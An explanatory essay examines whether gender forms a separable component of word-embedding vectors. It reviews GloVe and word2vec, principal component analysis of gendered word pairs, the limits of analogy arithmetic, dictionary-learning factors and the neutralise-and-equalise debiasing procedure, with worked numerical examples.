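# Whether the gender direction in word embeddings is a separable semantic component

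## What would make gender a separable part of a word's meaning?

A word embedding is a table that gives each word in a vocabulary a fixed list of numbers, called its vector. A program computes these numbers from a large body of text, using only which words occur near which. Words with related meanings end up with similar vectors, and differences between vectors seem to follow differences in meaning. For example, woman minus man and queen minus king point in roughly the same direction. One might therefore think of "female" as a component of meaning that the table stores in one place and that can be added to a word or removed from it.

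Researchers have tried to remove gender from word embeddings, mostly between 2015 and 2023 and often to make software fairer. Their attempts also bear on an older question in linguistics, whether word meanings have parts at all. But "gender is a component of the vector" can mean several things, some so weak that they are true of any embedding. The claim must therefore be made precise before any experiment can count for or against it.

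### How words get their vectors

The idea behind embeddings goes back to linguists of the 1950s such as Harris and Firth, who noticed that words with similar meanings turn up in similar surroundings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with the word ongchoi. Someone who reads that ongchoi is delicious sauteed with garlic and superb over rice, and who has met spinach and chard in sentences like these, will guess that ongchoi is a leafy green. (It is, more or less: another name for it is water spinach.)

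The crudest way to turn this into numbers is to count. For each word, a program counts how often every other word appears within, say, four words on either side. Here is a small corner of such a table, which Jurafsky and Martin give for the text of Wikipedia:

| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1683 | 1670 |
| information | 5 | 3982 | 3325 |

Each row is a vector, and researchers mostly compare rows by cosine similarity. They multiply the two rows coordinate by coordinate, add up the products to get the dot product (u·v), and divide by the lengths of both vectors. The result is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Without the division, common words would look similar to everything because their counts are bigger. On these three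 columns, *information* has a cosine of 0.996 with *digital* and 0.018 with *cherry*. If every vector is first rescaled to length 1, making it a unit vector, the dot product equals the cosine.

Real embeddings use a few hundred numbers per word, where a table of counts uses tens of thousands. The best-known program for making them is word2vec. Its skip-gram method, which Mikolov, Chen and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, uses each word to predict the words a short distance before and after it. In the common version, every word starts with two vectors of random numbers, one for its role as the current word and one for its role as a neighbour. When the program reaches the phrase "apricot jam", it moves the vector of "apricot" a little closer to the neighbour vector of "jam" and a little away from the neighbour vectors of some randomly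 drawn words, such as "Tolstoy" and "matrix".

The vectors for apricot and peach end up close because the same neighbouring words pull on both, although no step in this procedure compares the two. *An Analysis on the Learning Rules of the Skip-Gram Model* (2020) states that the vectors of words with similar contexts converge.

The other standard method, GloVe, starts from the counts, and its derivation gives a reason for expecting *differences* between vectors to mean something. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, compared the company of ice with that of steam. The word solid was 8.9 times as probable near ice as near steam, and gas only 0.085 times as probable, while water and fashion, which don't help to tell ice from steam, came out at 1.36 and 0.96. The ratio picks out what distinguishes the two words. So they built the method to make vector differences match the logarithm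 of that ratio:

(ice − steam) · k ≈ log [ P(k | ice) / P(k | steam) ]

Here k on the left is the neighbour vector of some third word, and P(k | ice) is that word's share of all the words found near ice. Replacing ice and steam with woman and man turns the equation king − queen = man − woman into a claim about text. If pregnant is more likely near woman than near man by some factor, it must be more likely near queen than near king by the same factor. The equation holds exactly only if the two ratios also match for every other word in the vocabulary, which would be surprising.

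Newer language models compute a new vector for a word each time it occurs, depending on the sentence. The Stanford NLP Group still maintains GloVe, an older kind of embedding that gives each word one fixed vector, with vectors labelled 2024 and an accompanying 2025 paper. Fixed vectors are convenient for studying the structure of word meaning.

None of the few hundred columns in the table has a label. They no longer correspond to individual words such as "pie", and there was never a column for sex. If gender has its own place in the table, it must be some combination of columns that someone has to find.

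### Do words have parts?

In the 1950s, well before word embeddings, European and American linguists developed componential analysis, which treats a word's meaning as a bundle of minimal features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning* represents man as [+human, +male, +mature] and woman as [+human, −male, +mature]. Katz and Fodor turned the idea into a theory of what speakers have in their heads. *Atomism and Semantics* quotes Katz and Postal's 1964 claim that "the meaning of a lexical item is not an undifferentiated whole"; they thought one could analyse it into "atomic conceptual elements". On this view, the same feature separates woman from man and aunt from uncle, which is why the vector arithmetic looked like a rediscovery.

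Linguists eventually gave up Katz's version, partly because it was attacked by semantic atomists, who hold that word meanings have no internal structure. Both sides agree that if Ann is a woman, Ann is female. Componential theories explain this by making "female" part of the meaning of "woman". Fodor, by then an atomist, argued in 1998 that the inference doesn't require such a part. It can rest on a necessary connection between the things the words apply to, just as whatever is water is H2O. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as hard to accept for a word like "bachelor". Nobody learns "bachelor" without learning that bachelors are unmarried, whereas many people use "water" without knowing any chemistry.

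Whether or not the atomists are right about English speakers, their distinction between what can be reliably inferred from a word and what is part of its meaning also applies to vectors. Someone might be able to infer a word's gender from its vector even if the vector has no separable gender component.

A second complication is that words also pick up gender from the words they appear with, while features like [−male] cover only the gender in a word's definition. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) asked crowd workers for examples of both kinds. They gave words like waitress and menswear for definitional gender, and sewing and football for stereotypical gender. Mother and king also have definitional gender, while nurse and captain have only stereotypical gender, since the definition of nurse doesn't exclude men as the definition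 of aunt does. From here on, a neutral word is any word without definitional gender, even if it appears mostly in male or female contexts.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam drew a similar distinction. He held that a competent speaker knows the stereotype of a tiger as a fierce, striped animal that lives in the jungle, but that this stereotype isn't the meaning of the word, because albino tigers and tigers in zoos are still tigers.

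In practice, it is often unclear whether a word is gendered by definition. To list such words, Bolukbasi and colleagues took 26,377 frequent words and phrases, picked those whose dictionary definitions contained words like *female*, *man* or *sister*, and removed false matches such as *mating* by hand, which left 218. They acknowledge that the choice is partly subjective. *Rabbi* is strongly associated with men, but some congregations have women as rabbis, and *nursing* can mean either a gender-neutral profession or breastfeeding. The program that makes the embedding has no such list, so it uses all the text around *nurse*, whether about hospitals or women, to set the same few hundred numbers.

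### Any vector splits in two

Suppose now that someone has a gender direction g, a unit vector estimated from differences between paired words such as she and he. Then every word vector w splits into two pieces:

w = (w·g)g + w⊥

The number w·g is the word's coordinate along the gender direction g, so (w·g)g is the part of its vector that lies along g. The rest, w⊥, is the residual vector, which is perpendicular to g. Projecting out gender means removing (w·g)g and keeping w⊥.

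The equation holds for every unit vector g, because w⊥ is defined as whatever remains after the subtraction. So although it gives the gender part and remainder that the componential theory predicts, it isn't evidence for the theory. For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and g = (1, 0), the pieces are (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8). With g = (0.8, 0.6), they are (0.768, 0.576) and (−0.168, 0.224), which also add up to w. In an embedding, g could run from Tuesday to pizza, and every word would then have a Tuesday-to-pizza component and a remainder free of it, but nobody would conclude that this component is part of the meaning of grandmother.

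The result of the subtraction can be informative. Schmidt (2015), in *Rejecting the gender binary*, gives an example from an embedding of old newspapers. He removed from *bank* its components along *cashier*, *depositors* and *check*, then looked up the words closest to the remainder. Apart from forms of *bank* itself, the closest was *river*. The algebra would have worked equally well with three irrelevant words, but finding *river* showed that he had removed the financial sense and left another in place.

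### Four tests

So the claim that gender is a separable component has to be about how words behave before and after gender is separated out. It should mean at least that the gender direction is shared, complete, selective and recombinable.

*Shared* means that many pairs differ by the same vector. Bolukbasi and colleagues describe a naive picture, which they call a caricature, in which "grandmother" is "wise" plus "gal" and "grandfather" is "wise" plus "guy". Subtracting "grandfather" from "grandmother" then leaves "gal" minus "guy", and that difference is g. One reason to doubt this picture is that "grandfather" is also a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation, so its vector reflects legal contexts that the vector for "grandmother" does not.

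How well real pairs agree has to be measured, and one measure is the cosine between their gender differences. Two random directions in 300 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.06 of zero. A cosine of 0.4 between two gender differences would therefore be well above chance, but the two would still not be close to the same vector. Cosine also ignores length, so even perfectly parallel differences might not be equal.

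*Complete* means that removing the direction removes the gender information. After projection, nurse and captain both have a coordinate of exactly zero along g, but this follows from the arithmetic of projection and would hold for any direction. The removal is complete only if nobody can tell, from the residual vectors alone, which of the two words used to lean female.

Researchers usually test for remaining gender information by training a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort vectors into classes, and then trying it on words that weren't in the training data. A linear classifier, such as logistic regression or a linear support vector machine, gives each coordinate a weight, adds up the weighted coordinates and checks whether the total passes a threshold. This amounts to making one flat cut through the space. A non-linear classifier, such as a neural network with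 hidden layers, can make a curved cut. If the female-leaning words formed a shell around the male-leaning ones, a curved cut could separate the two groups but a flat one couldn't. Gender information may therefore remain even if no linear classifier can find it. Researchers have recovered gender from residual vectors with both kinds of classifier.

Someone might object that completeness is too strict a requirement. The residual vector of nurse should still carry information about hospitals, and if words about hospitals mostly lean female, a classifier can predict the gender correctly from the topic. It is then unclear whether the vector contains gender information or only hospital information from which gender can be inferred, which is the atomists' gap again. Aunt and uncle don't help here, because their residual vectors coincide exactly when their difference is a multiple of g, and that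 is nearly the same as the shared test. Completeness adds something new only for neutral words, where it is also hardest to say what should disappear.

*Selective* means that removing the direction leaves other meaning intact. In the reviews of college teachers that Schmidt used for another embedding, students apply "bubbly" almost only to women, but the word also describes personality, so it should still be close to "upbeat" after the projection.

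This test is easy to pass on its own. The squared coordinates of a unit vector along 300 perpendicular directions add up to 1, so an arbitrary direction accounts for 1/300 of the total on average, and removing it changes very little. Completeness is also easy to achieve alone, because if every vector is set to zero, no classifier can find gender or anything else. It is hard to achieve both together. Bolukbasi and colleagues set two such goals, which were to reduce gender associations among neutral words and to keep useful associations, such as those among words about fashion or football. They illustrated the difficulty with *mathematician* and *geometry*. Both words lean male, but they would be similar even if neither did, and nobody knows in advance how much of their similarity to remove.

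*Recombinable* means that one can replace the component's value with the opposite value. If the gender coordinate of "king" is replaced with a female one, the nearest word should be "queen". The female value has to come from other words, such as "woman" and "man", because copying it from "queen" would include part of the answer in the test.

This test is the closest to the old feature notation, where changing [+male] to [−male] turns the entry for king into the entry for queen and no other. The usual search for analogies is less strict. As Bolukbasi and colleagues explain, the word nearest to the computed point is often the one the calculation started from, so the standard definition excludes it. A program can therefore return queen even when the computed point is closer to king. If all pairs differed by exactly the same vector, recombination would always succeed and no word would need to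 be excluded. When the differences are only roughly the same, a correct answer also depends on how many other words, such as princess and monarch, lie nearby.

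## Do male and female word pairs differ by the same direction?

Male and female word pairs differ in more than gender. For example, man appears in "oh man!", in "man the station" and in sentences about people of either sex, and woman has none of these uses. If the pairs differed only by a shared gender component, one pair would be enough to find it, and subtracting he from she would give a vector that also separates queen from king and aunt from uncle. Bolukbasi and colleagues instead combined ten pairs, so that the peculiarities of each would partly cancel and the gender component would remain.

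### Ten pairs, one direction

They used Google's word2vec embedding of news articles, which has 300 numbers per word, and rescaled every vector to length 1. They also tested each pair separately on words suggested by crowd workers, using the 50 female and 50 male words most often suggested as gendered by definition, and another 50 of each for stereotypes. With the pair she and he, for example, a word counted as female if it was closer to she than to he. Random guessing would get half of the words right.

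| Pair | Definitional words sorted correctly | Stereotypical words sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| she – he | 92% | 89% |
| her – his | 84% | 87% |
| woman – man | 90% | 83% |
| Mary – John | 75% | 87% |
| herself – himself | 93% | 89% |
| daughter – son | 93% | 91% |
| mother – father | 91% | 85% |
| gal – guy | 85% | 85% |
| girl – boy | 90% | 86% |
| female – male | 84% | 75% |

Every pair does much better than guessing, even on the stereotypical words. With only 100 words per list, a gap of two or three points means little, so daughter–son and she–he are effectively tied. Mary–John is the worst pair for definitional words but does well on stereotypes, perhaps because first names appear in text near words for what the people with those names do.

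The directions from two word pairs can each sort 92% of words correctly and still be quite different, because many boundaries put a word like *waitress* on the correct side.

To compare the directions themselves, Bolukbasi and colleagues used principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors. They took the difference within each pair (she − he, her − his and so on) and rescaled it to length 1, so that pairs whose words lie far apart would not count for more. Call these ten unit vectors d₁ to d₁₀. The first principal component is the unit vector g that makes the following sum as large as possible:

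(d₁·g)² + (d₂·g)² + … + (d₁₀·g)²

Each term is a squared cosine, so dividing the sum by ten gives a number between 0 and 1, the share of the variance that g explains. The second component is the best direction at right angles to g, the third is the best at right angles to both, and so on.

The first component would explain 100% of the variance if the ten differences were parallel, and each component would explain 10% if they were all perpendicular to one another. Random directions in 300 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. As a chance baseline, Bolukbasi and colleagues drew ten random vectors a thousand times and averaged the results. The share of variance explained declined gradually from the first component to the tenth. For the gender pairs, the first component explained the majority of the variance, far more than any other, so the researchers took it as the gender direction g.

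The first component can have a much larger share than any other even when the pairs are far from parallel. Suppose, for simplicity, that any two of the ten differences have the same cosine c. Then the first component's share is (1 + 9c)/10, and the other nine components split the rest equally. That share reaches one half when c is only 0.44, an angle of 64 degrees. A chart of the shares would then show one bar at 50% and nine bars below 6%. This would seem to clearly support a single gender direction, despite the wide angle between any two differences. Each difference would have a cosine of 0.71 with g, higher than with any other difference, because g points along their average.

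The tall first bar is therefore good evidence that the pairs have something in common, but much weaker evidence that they differ by the same vector. Bolukbasi and colleagues themselves write that the differences "are not parallel in practice".

Keeping the same words but shuffling their partners, so that *she* might be paired with *father* and *mother* with *his*, helps show what the original pairs have in common. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, made this comparison as part of a study of how word lists affect measurements of bias. Later, van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rebuilt the experiments from scratch because the original code was not public, and trained embeddings on about 8,900 *New York Times* articles. With the correct partners, the first component almost always explained a much larger share of the variance than any other, and the words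 at its two ends divided neatly into male and female. With shuffled partners, the shares usually fell more gradually from one component to the next. Gendered words still appeared at the ends of the first component, but *she* and *his* were at the same end, and *her* also appeared on the second component.

This makes sense if the difference she − father contains gender plus whatever separates pronouns from relatives. Matching the words properly cancels most of the second part. So the pairs do share a gender difference, but careful matching is needed to reveal it. van der Togt and colleagues also found a few word lists for which the shuffled partners gave a stronger first component than the correct ones. A dominant component can evidently come from something other than the intended contrast, so someone has to examine the words along it to identify the source.

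### What the choice of words brings in

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons why the differences aren't parallel. Some words, such as man and grandfather, have extra senses. Different pairs also carry different stereotypes. And word counts in any finite text depend partly on chance, so another set of newspapers would give slightly different counts. More text would reduce the effect of chance, but not of the extra senses or the stereotypes.

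The words *female* and *male* both have positive coordinates along g, which puts both on the female side, with *female* further out. Bolukbasi and colleagues speculate that the cause is phrases such as "male nurse" and "male escort", which put *male* next to words that otherwise appear in female contexts. This isn't really evidence against a shared difference, since female − male still points the right way. But it does show that the sign of a word's coordinate isn't a reliable guide to its gender, since *male*, which would be the clearest possible case of [+male] in the old feature notation, falls on the female side.

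Whether a profession leans male or female often depends on which pair one uses. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson, 2020) took the same ten pairs and the same news embedding, and scored 320 professions with one pair at a time. All ten pairs agreed on the direction of the lean for only about a quarter of the professions. *Surgeon*, for example, leans male according to she–he and female according to woman–man. Agreement between the pairs, measured by kappa, was 0.42 or 0.45, depending on how the vectors were normalised. Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

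Smaller changes in wording also affected the results. Scoring the professions with gal–guy and then with the capitalised Gal–Guy gave results that agreed barely more than chance (kappa = 0.03). With she–he as the pair, *surgeon* leaned male but *surgeons* leaned female.

These numbers look very bad for a shared direction, but part of the disagreement may come from where zero falls. When all vectors have length 1, a word's score for woman–man is its similarity to woman minus its similarity to man. Suppose that the other uses of man, such as "oh man!", slightly lower its similarity to every profession by the same amount. All professions then shift towards the female side, and those that were only slightly male change sign, although the order from most male to most female stays the same. Kappa would count each change of sign as a disagreement.

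The order of occupations may be more stable than the signs of their scores. Bolukbasi and colleagues scored occupations with she–he in the news embedding and again in a GloVe embedding of web pages, and the two rankings correlated at 0.81. However, they used the same pair both times, so the result doesn't show how well ten different pairs would agree on the order.

If all words with definitional gender share the same gender difference, a direction learned from words for people should also work for animals. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson tested this with 13 pairs such as hen and rooster, and also tested personality traits that a classic psychological questionnaire treats as masculine or feminine. No scoring method reached an average kappa above 0.42 with the expected genders on either list, although the animals did better than the traits. With woman–man as the base pair, a method that counts male-leaning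 and female-leaning words among a word's nearest neighbours classed *bull* as female. As with *male*, a single word can be misclassified even if the difference between the two words in its pair is correct. Still, animals such as roosters should be easy to classify, and the word pairs for people do not classify them reliably.

The ten pairs are also fairly similar. They are pronouns, close relatives, everyday words for people and one pair of names. Researchers have used much more varied lists. Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 word lists from 18 widely cited papers on measuring bias. One list for "female" contains *sister, mother, aunt, grandmother*, while another includes *nun, heroine* and *businesswoman*. A third begins with *baker, counselor, nanny, librarians* and *socialite*, so the list meant to define gender already contains stereotypes.

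They measured how well a direction separates two lists by ranking the whole vocabulary along it and comparing the lists' average ranks, scaled so that 1 means the greatest separation. Female against male relatives scored 0.909. A list with *countrywoman, sororal* and *witches*, set against one with *countryman, fraternal, wizards* and *manservant*, scored only 0.375. These words are just as gendered by definition as *mother* and *father*, but some of them are rare, and rare words have less reliable vectors. Word frequency can also influence the direction itself.

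Even the 0.909 doesn't show that *aunt* and *uncle* differ in the same way as *mother* and *father*. When Antoniak and Mimno generated word lists at random, a list with words like *shop* and *restaurant* separated perfectly, at 1.000, from one with words like *sports* and *soccer*. Any two distinct topics will do this, so a high score shows only that female and male relatives form two distinct groups.

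They also measured how close six of the female lists were to a vector for unpleasantness. The results were similar across lists in embeddings of romance-novel reviews but varied widely in embeddings of history and biography reviews. They saw similar variation in the much larger Google News embedding, so the small size of the review collections can't be the whole explanation.

### King minus man plus woman

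The most famous evidence for a shared gender vector is the equation king − man + woman = queen. A program computes the left side from the words' vectors. The result almost never matches a word's vector exactly, so the program returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to it.

The search usually leaves out king, man and woman, but Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, allowed the words in each puzzle as answers. He used skip-gram embeddings of web pages and Wikipedia, and a standard set of puzzles covering 14 relations, such as countries and their currencies, singulars and plurals, and male and female. The nearest word was the one in king's position in 93% of cases and the one in woman's position in another 5%, so it was the correct answer in at most 2%.

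The figure depends on the embedding. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, ran the same puzzles on the Google News vectors, and accuracy dropped from 74% to 21% when the input words were allowed as answers. One answer was "man is to king as woman is to king".

Geometry explains why king − man + woman tends to be closer to king than to queen. If d is woman − man and e is queen − king, the computed point is king + d. Its distance from king is the length of d, and its distance from queen is the length of d − e. When all word vectors have length 1, the word with the highest cosine is also the closest word, so queen ranks above king only if d − e is shorter than d. If d and e are equally long, the angle between them must be less than 60 degrees, which means a cosine above 0.5.

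So the unrestricted version is a reasonable test of whether two pairs differ by roughly the same vector, and most puzzles fail it. In the simplified example above, where any two of the ten gender differences had a cosine of 0.44, it would always rank king above queen, provided the differences were equally long. Yet in a principal component analysis of the same ten pairs, the first component would explain much more of the variance than any other.

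Linzen acknowledges that a person solving the puzzle would rule out the words in the question, as most programs do. But if a program applies that rule, a correct answer no longer shows that the vectors themselves are arranged correctly.

Linzen tested how much of the success comes from the neighbourhood alone by trying simpler methods on an embedding trained with a window of five words on either side. Ordinary analogy arithmetic, with the input words excluded, got 60% right. Returning the nearest neighbour of the third word got about 24%, and adding the second and third words without subtracting the first (woman + king) got about 31%. The difference between man and woman therefore accounts for some of the success, since neither simpler method comes close to the full one.

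For some relations, the difference matters little. The neighbour method alone solved 70% of the plural puzzles, because the nearest neighbour of a singular noun is often its plural. Subtracting the difference instead of adding it still solved 45% of them. Reversing the puzzles lowered accuracy in most categories, by 11 points on average, although a reversed puzzle uses the same difference with the sign flipped.

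Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, likewise found that the method depends on how similar the vectors are to begin with, and rejected it as a model of how words are related. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, approached the question from psychology, where the idea that analogies form parallelograms is much older than word2vec. They found that vector differences matched people's judgments of how similar two relations are for some kinds of relation, but matched them poorly for others.

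Gender puzzles are also complicated by the many words that have no male or female partner. In the Google News vectors, "he is to doctor as she is to ..." gives *nurse*, and "man is to doctor as woman is to ..." gives *gynecologist*. Nissim and colleagues point out that *doctor* was not an allowed answer in either case. When they allowed it, *doctor* came first in both. The title of the paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues pairs man with computer programmer and woman with homemaker, but for that puzzle too, the program returned *computer programmer* for woman once that answer was allowed.

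The arithmetic leaves both *doctor* and *king* unchanged. Separability predicts this for *doctor*, which is a neutral word, but *king* should have become *queen*, so the *doctor* result is not good evidence for separability. The added difference is either too small or points too far from the right direction to move most words out of their own neighbourhood. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson explain the *homemaker* result similarly. They think it arises because *man* and *woman* are very similar words, and that it is little evidence of stereotypes.

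People also choose which queries to pose and which answers to report. Nissim and colleagues describe a paper on racial and religious stereotypes whose first version accidentally had the queries backwards. Its writers still found the kind of biased answers they expected, by looking further down the list of candidates.

A procedure from Bolukbasi and colleagues avoids some of this freedom, and its results make the shared direction look better. They started from only she and he and scored all pairs of words x and y by the cosine between she − he and x − y. To keep the pairs meaningful, they allowed only words within a distance of 1 of each other, which for vectors of length 1 means an angle of at most 60 degrees. Ten crowd workers then judged each of the top 150 pairs. Of these, 72 were rated gender-appropriate by at least half the workers, including queen–king, sister–brother, waitress–waiter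 and convent–monastery, and 29 were rated as stereotypes by at least half, such as sewing–carpentry.

The program chose from the whole vocabulary and was given no information about queens or convents, so definitional pairs would be unlikely to make up so much of the list unless they substantially shared a direction. But the procedure selects the pairs most nearly parallel to *she − he*, so pairs that fit badly never appear. It also can't pair *doctor* with *doctor*, because the difference between a word and itself has no direction.

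### Looking for gender without word pairs

All of this evidence relies on a list of words already known to be male or female. If gender is a natural component of the embedding, one might expect to find it without such a list.

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, used independent component analysis to look for components. This method rescales the space so that the vocabulary is equally spread out in all directions, then rotates the axes until the words' coordinates along each axis look as little like a bell curve as possible. A mixture of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve, so an axis whose values look very unlike one is probably not a mixture.

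The axes it finds are easy to interpret. In a skip-gram embedding with 300 axes, *ferrari* is roughly cars plus italian, and *kurosawa* is film plus japanese, much like the bundles of features in componential analysis. Yamagiwa and colleagues analysed seven languages separately, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, and most of the first 100 English axes had good matches in the other languages. Their main examples of matching axes are first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants, and meals. Gender is not among them, but they cover only a handful of the 300 axes.

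There is some reason to think the usual gender direction would not be one of these axes. When Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson scored 48,088 common words with each of the ten gender pairs, the scores roughly followed a bell curve. Independent component analysis searches for directions whose scores do not follow a bell curve, on the assumption that a bell curve suggests a mixture of components. However, this inference is weak. Fewer than 1% of the words in Bolukbasi and colleagues' list were gendered by definition, so a component with large values for those words and tiny values for all others would barely show in a chart of the whole vocabulary.

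Dictionary learning leaves more room for small components, because it can use more directions than the embedding has dimensions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, learned 1,000 directions, which they call factors, from GloVe vectors with 300 numbers each. They approximated every word vector x as a weighted sum of the factors φ:

x ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₁₀₀₀φ₁₀₀₀

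The weights α cannot be negative, and a penalty on their size keeps most of them at zero, so each word uses only a few factors. The program starts with a set of factors and finds the best weights for each word. It then adjusts the factors to reduce the remaining error, and repeats the two steps. Zhang and his co-workers did not specify the factors' meanings in advance. They named each factor afterwards by reading the words with the largest weights on it.

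Factor 886 was named "female". The list of its top words begins with *her, queen, herself, she, actress, feminist, heroine, princess, empress, sisters, woman, dowager, lady, sister, mother*. In a selection of male and female words, all the male words had a weight of exactly zero on this factor, while the female words had high weights. This is probably the best evidence that gender, or at least femaleness, is a real component of these vectors and not just something researchers impose by choosing pairs.

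Unlike the gender direction g, which has a male end and a female end with neutral words somewhere in between, factor 886 has only a female end, and king has none of it. Linguists describe actor and actress in much the same way, treating the male form as the default and the female form as the marked one. But factor 886 lacks a male end partly because the method doesn't allow negative weights, so a male end would have needed a separate factor.

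The factor also isn't purely gender. The two dozen words that Zhang, Chen and colleagues list for it include family words (*mother, daughter, sisters*) and many words for royalty, but no clothes or first names. Since mothers and princesses are female by definition, this may only reflect which words for women are common in English. The list also includes *feminist* and *feminism*, which are harder to explain that way because men can be feminists too, and *née*, which introduces a married woman's original surname and is typical of biographies of women. *Dowager* comes before *mother* in the list, although a component that meant only "female" would presumably be equally strong in both.

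They also tested whether the factor can turn a male word into a female one. When they added four times the female factor to king, the nearest word was queen. This is a moderate change, since the factor has length 1 and the word vectors have an average length of about 7.2. If the factor were at right angles to king, the addition would turn the vector by 29 degrees and leave it with a cosine of 0.87 to the original. Queen would need a higher cosine than that to be the nearest word if king was also allowed as an answer, and the result is impressive only in that case.

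Ordinary arithmetic still failed on other pairs. For example, wife − husband + policeman gave *policemen* instead of *policewoman*. To fix such errors, Zhang, Chen and colleagues grouped related factors together. For a gender puzzle, they accepted an answer only if it had a higher weight on the female group than the male words did. Using a corresponding rule for each kind of relation raised accuracy across all the GloVe puzzles from 72.7% to 78.0%. So a vector can contain information about a relation that the difference between another pair of words doesn't capture.

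The factors also suggest that *king* and *queen* are an unusually convenient example, because they match even in a sense unrelated to monarchs. Both words rank high on a factor named "royal". But *queen* is also among the top words of a "bedding" factor, along with *mattress* and *pillow*, and *king* has a good deal of the same factor, because both are sizes of bed. The bedding factor shows up in vectors trained on web pages but is missing from *king* in vectors trained only on Wikipedia, where *king* occurs near royal words over 30 times as often as near words for bedding.

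## What does projecting out the gender direction change?

In October 2015, Schmidt tried removing gender from an entire 500-dimensional word embedding, which he had trained on about 14 million student reviews of college teachers. He subtracted each word vector's component along he − she and then its component along man − woman. He called this "vector rejection", which is another name for projecting out.

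Before the subtraction, the words closest to *she* included *her*, *lady*, *woman*, *bubbly* and *ditzy*. Afterwards, *he* was the closest word and *his* the third closest, while *lady* and *woman* dropped out of the top twenty. *Guy* rose from 1,826th to about sixth.

*He* had to be the nearest neighbor of *she*, because projecting out he − she gives the two words identical vectors. *Guy* is more informative because it was not used in the subtraction. Most of what had separated it from *she* must have lain along the two directions that Schmidt removed. Part of the shift, though, occurs because *she* now sits about halfway between the old positions of *she* and *he*, which brings it nearer to anything that was near *he*.

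The neighbours of *bubbly* changed less. *Upbeat* and *energetic* moved closer, *perky* and *spunky* moved away, and words like *charismatic* and *animated* rose a lot. So the personality part of its meaning remained, as the selective test requires.

Schmidt then looked for pairs of words that mean the same apart from gender. He matched male-leaning words with female-leaning ones in the altered embedding, and found 377 pairs in which each word was the other's closest match. He ranked them by how much of the gap between the two words the projection had closed. He–she is first and uncle–aunt 12th, but trumpet–flute is 29th and surgeon–nurse 32nd, both ahead of king–queen at 59th. The projection brings together words whose contexts differ mainly in the gender of the people involved, even when, as with trumpet and flute, their definitions have nothing to do with gender.

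### Neutralise, equalise, soften

Schmidt's method also removes gender from *aunt*. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to keep it there while removing it from *nurse*, so their 2016 procedure treats words that are gendered by definition differently from words that aren't.

The first step, neutralise, applies to every word that is not on their list of words with definitional gender. It projects out the gender direction g and rescales the residual vector w⊥ to length 1:

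new w = w⊥ / |w⊥|

The second step, equalise, applies to pairs such as grandmother and grandfather. It gives both words the same residual vector and places them at equal distances on either side of zero along g. For a female word a and a male word b:

μ = (a + b) / 2

ν = μ − (μ·g)g

new a = ν + √(1 − |ν|²) g

new b = ν − √(1 − |ν|²) g

Here ν is the average of the two word vectors with its gender component removed, and the square root is the gender coordinate that brings the total length back to 1.

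Suppose that an embedding had just three coordinates, for gender, family and childcare, and that female words were positive on the first. (Real coordinates have no such labels, and these numbers are invented.) Then g = (1, 0, 0), and the two steps work like this:

| | Original | After neutralising | After equalising as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| babysit | (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |
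| grandmother | (0.36, 0.8, 0.48) | (0.36, 0.8, 0.48) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| grandfather | (−0.36, 0.8, −0.48) | (−0.36, 0.8, −0.48) | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| cosine of babysit and grandmother | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| cosine of babysit and grandfather | −0.14 | 0.10 | 0.48 |

Neutralising sets the first coordinate of *babysit* to zero, which leaves (0, 0.48, 0.64). Dividing by its length, 0.8, gives the unit vector (0, 0.6, 0.8). But *babysit* is still far closer to *grandmother* than to *grandfather*, because those two words also differ in the childcare coordinate.

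Equalising fixes that. The average of the two grandparent vectors is (0, 0.8, 0), which has no gender component to remove, so ν is the same vector. Since ν has length 0.8, the gender components of the new unit vectors are ±√(1 − 0.64) = ±0.6, which gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8, 0). Any neutralised word is now equally close to both, whatever its other coordinates are.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give the example of *babysit*, which is much closer to *grandmother* than to *grandfather*, and they count this difference as a gender bias specific to that pair. Equalising removes it along with every other difference between the two words, including the one that comes from the legal sense of *grandfather*.

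In the example, the gender coordinates of the grandparents grew from 0.36 to 0.6. Averaging cancelled the childcare coordinate and left a shorter vector, and the formula makes up the missing length with gender. The same thing happens to real words. Responsibly's *Demo*, a walk-through of an open-source Python library, repeats the procedure on the Google News vectors and lists the gender coordinates before and after equalising. Those figures are also enough to work out how far apart the two words were originally, and what share of the squared distance between them lay along g:

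| Pair | Gender coordinates before | After | Share of squared distance along g, before |
|---|---|---|---|
| she – he | 0.47, −0.36 | ±0.44 | 89% |
| woman – man | 0.34, −0.22 | ±0.35 | 67% |
| sister – brother | 0.31, −0.22 | ±0.38 | 48% |
| queen – king | 0.35, −0.15 | ±0.43 | 35% |
| grandmother – grandfather | 0.21, −0.17 | ±0.37 | 27% |
| convent – monastery | 0.26, 0.01 | ±0.42 | 11% |

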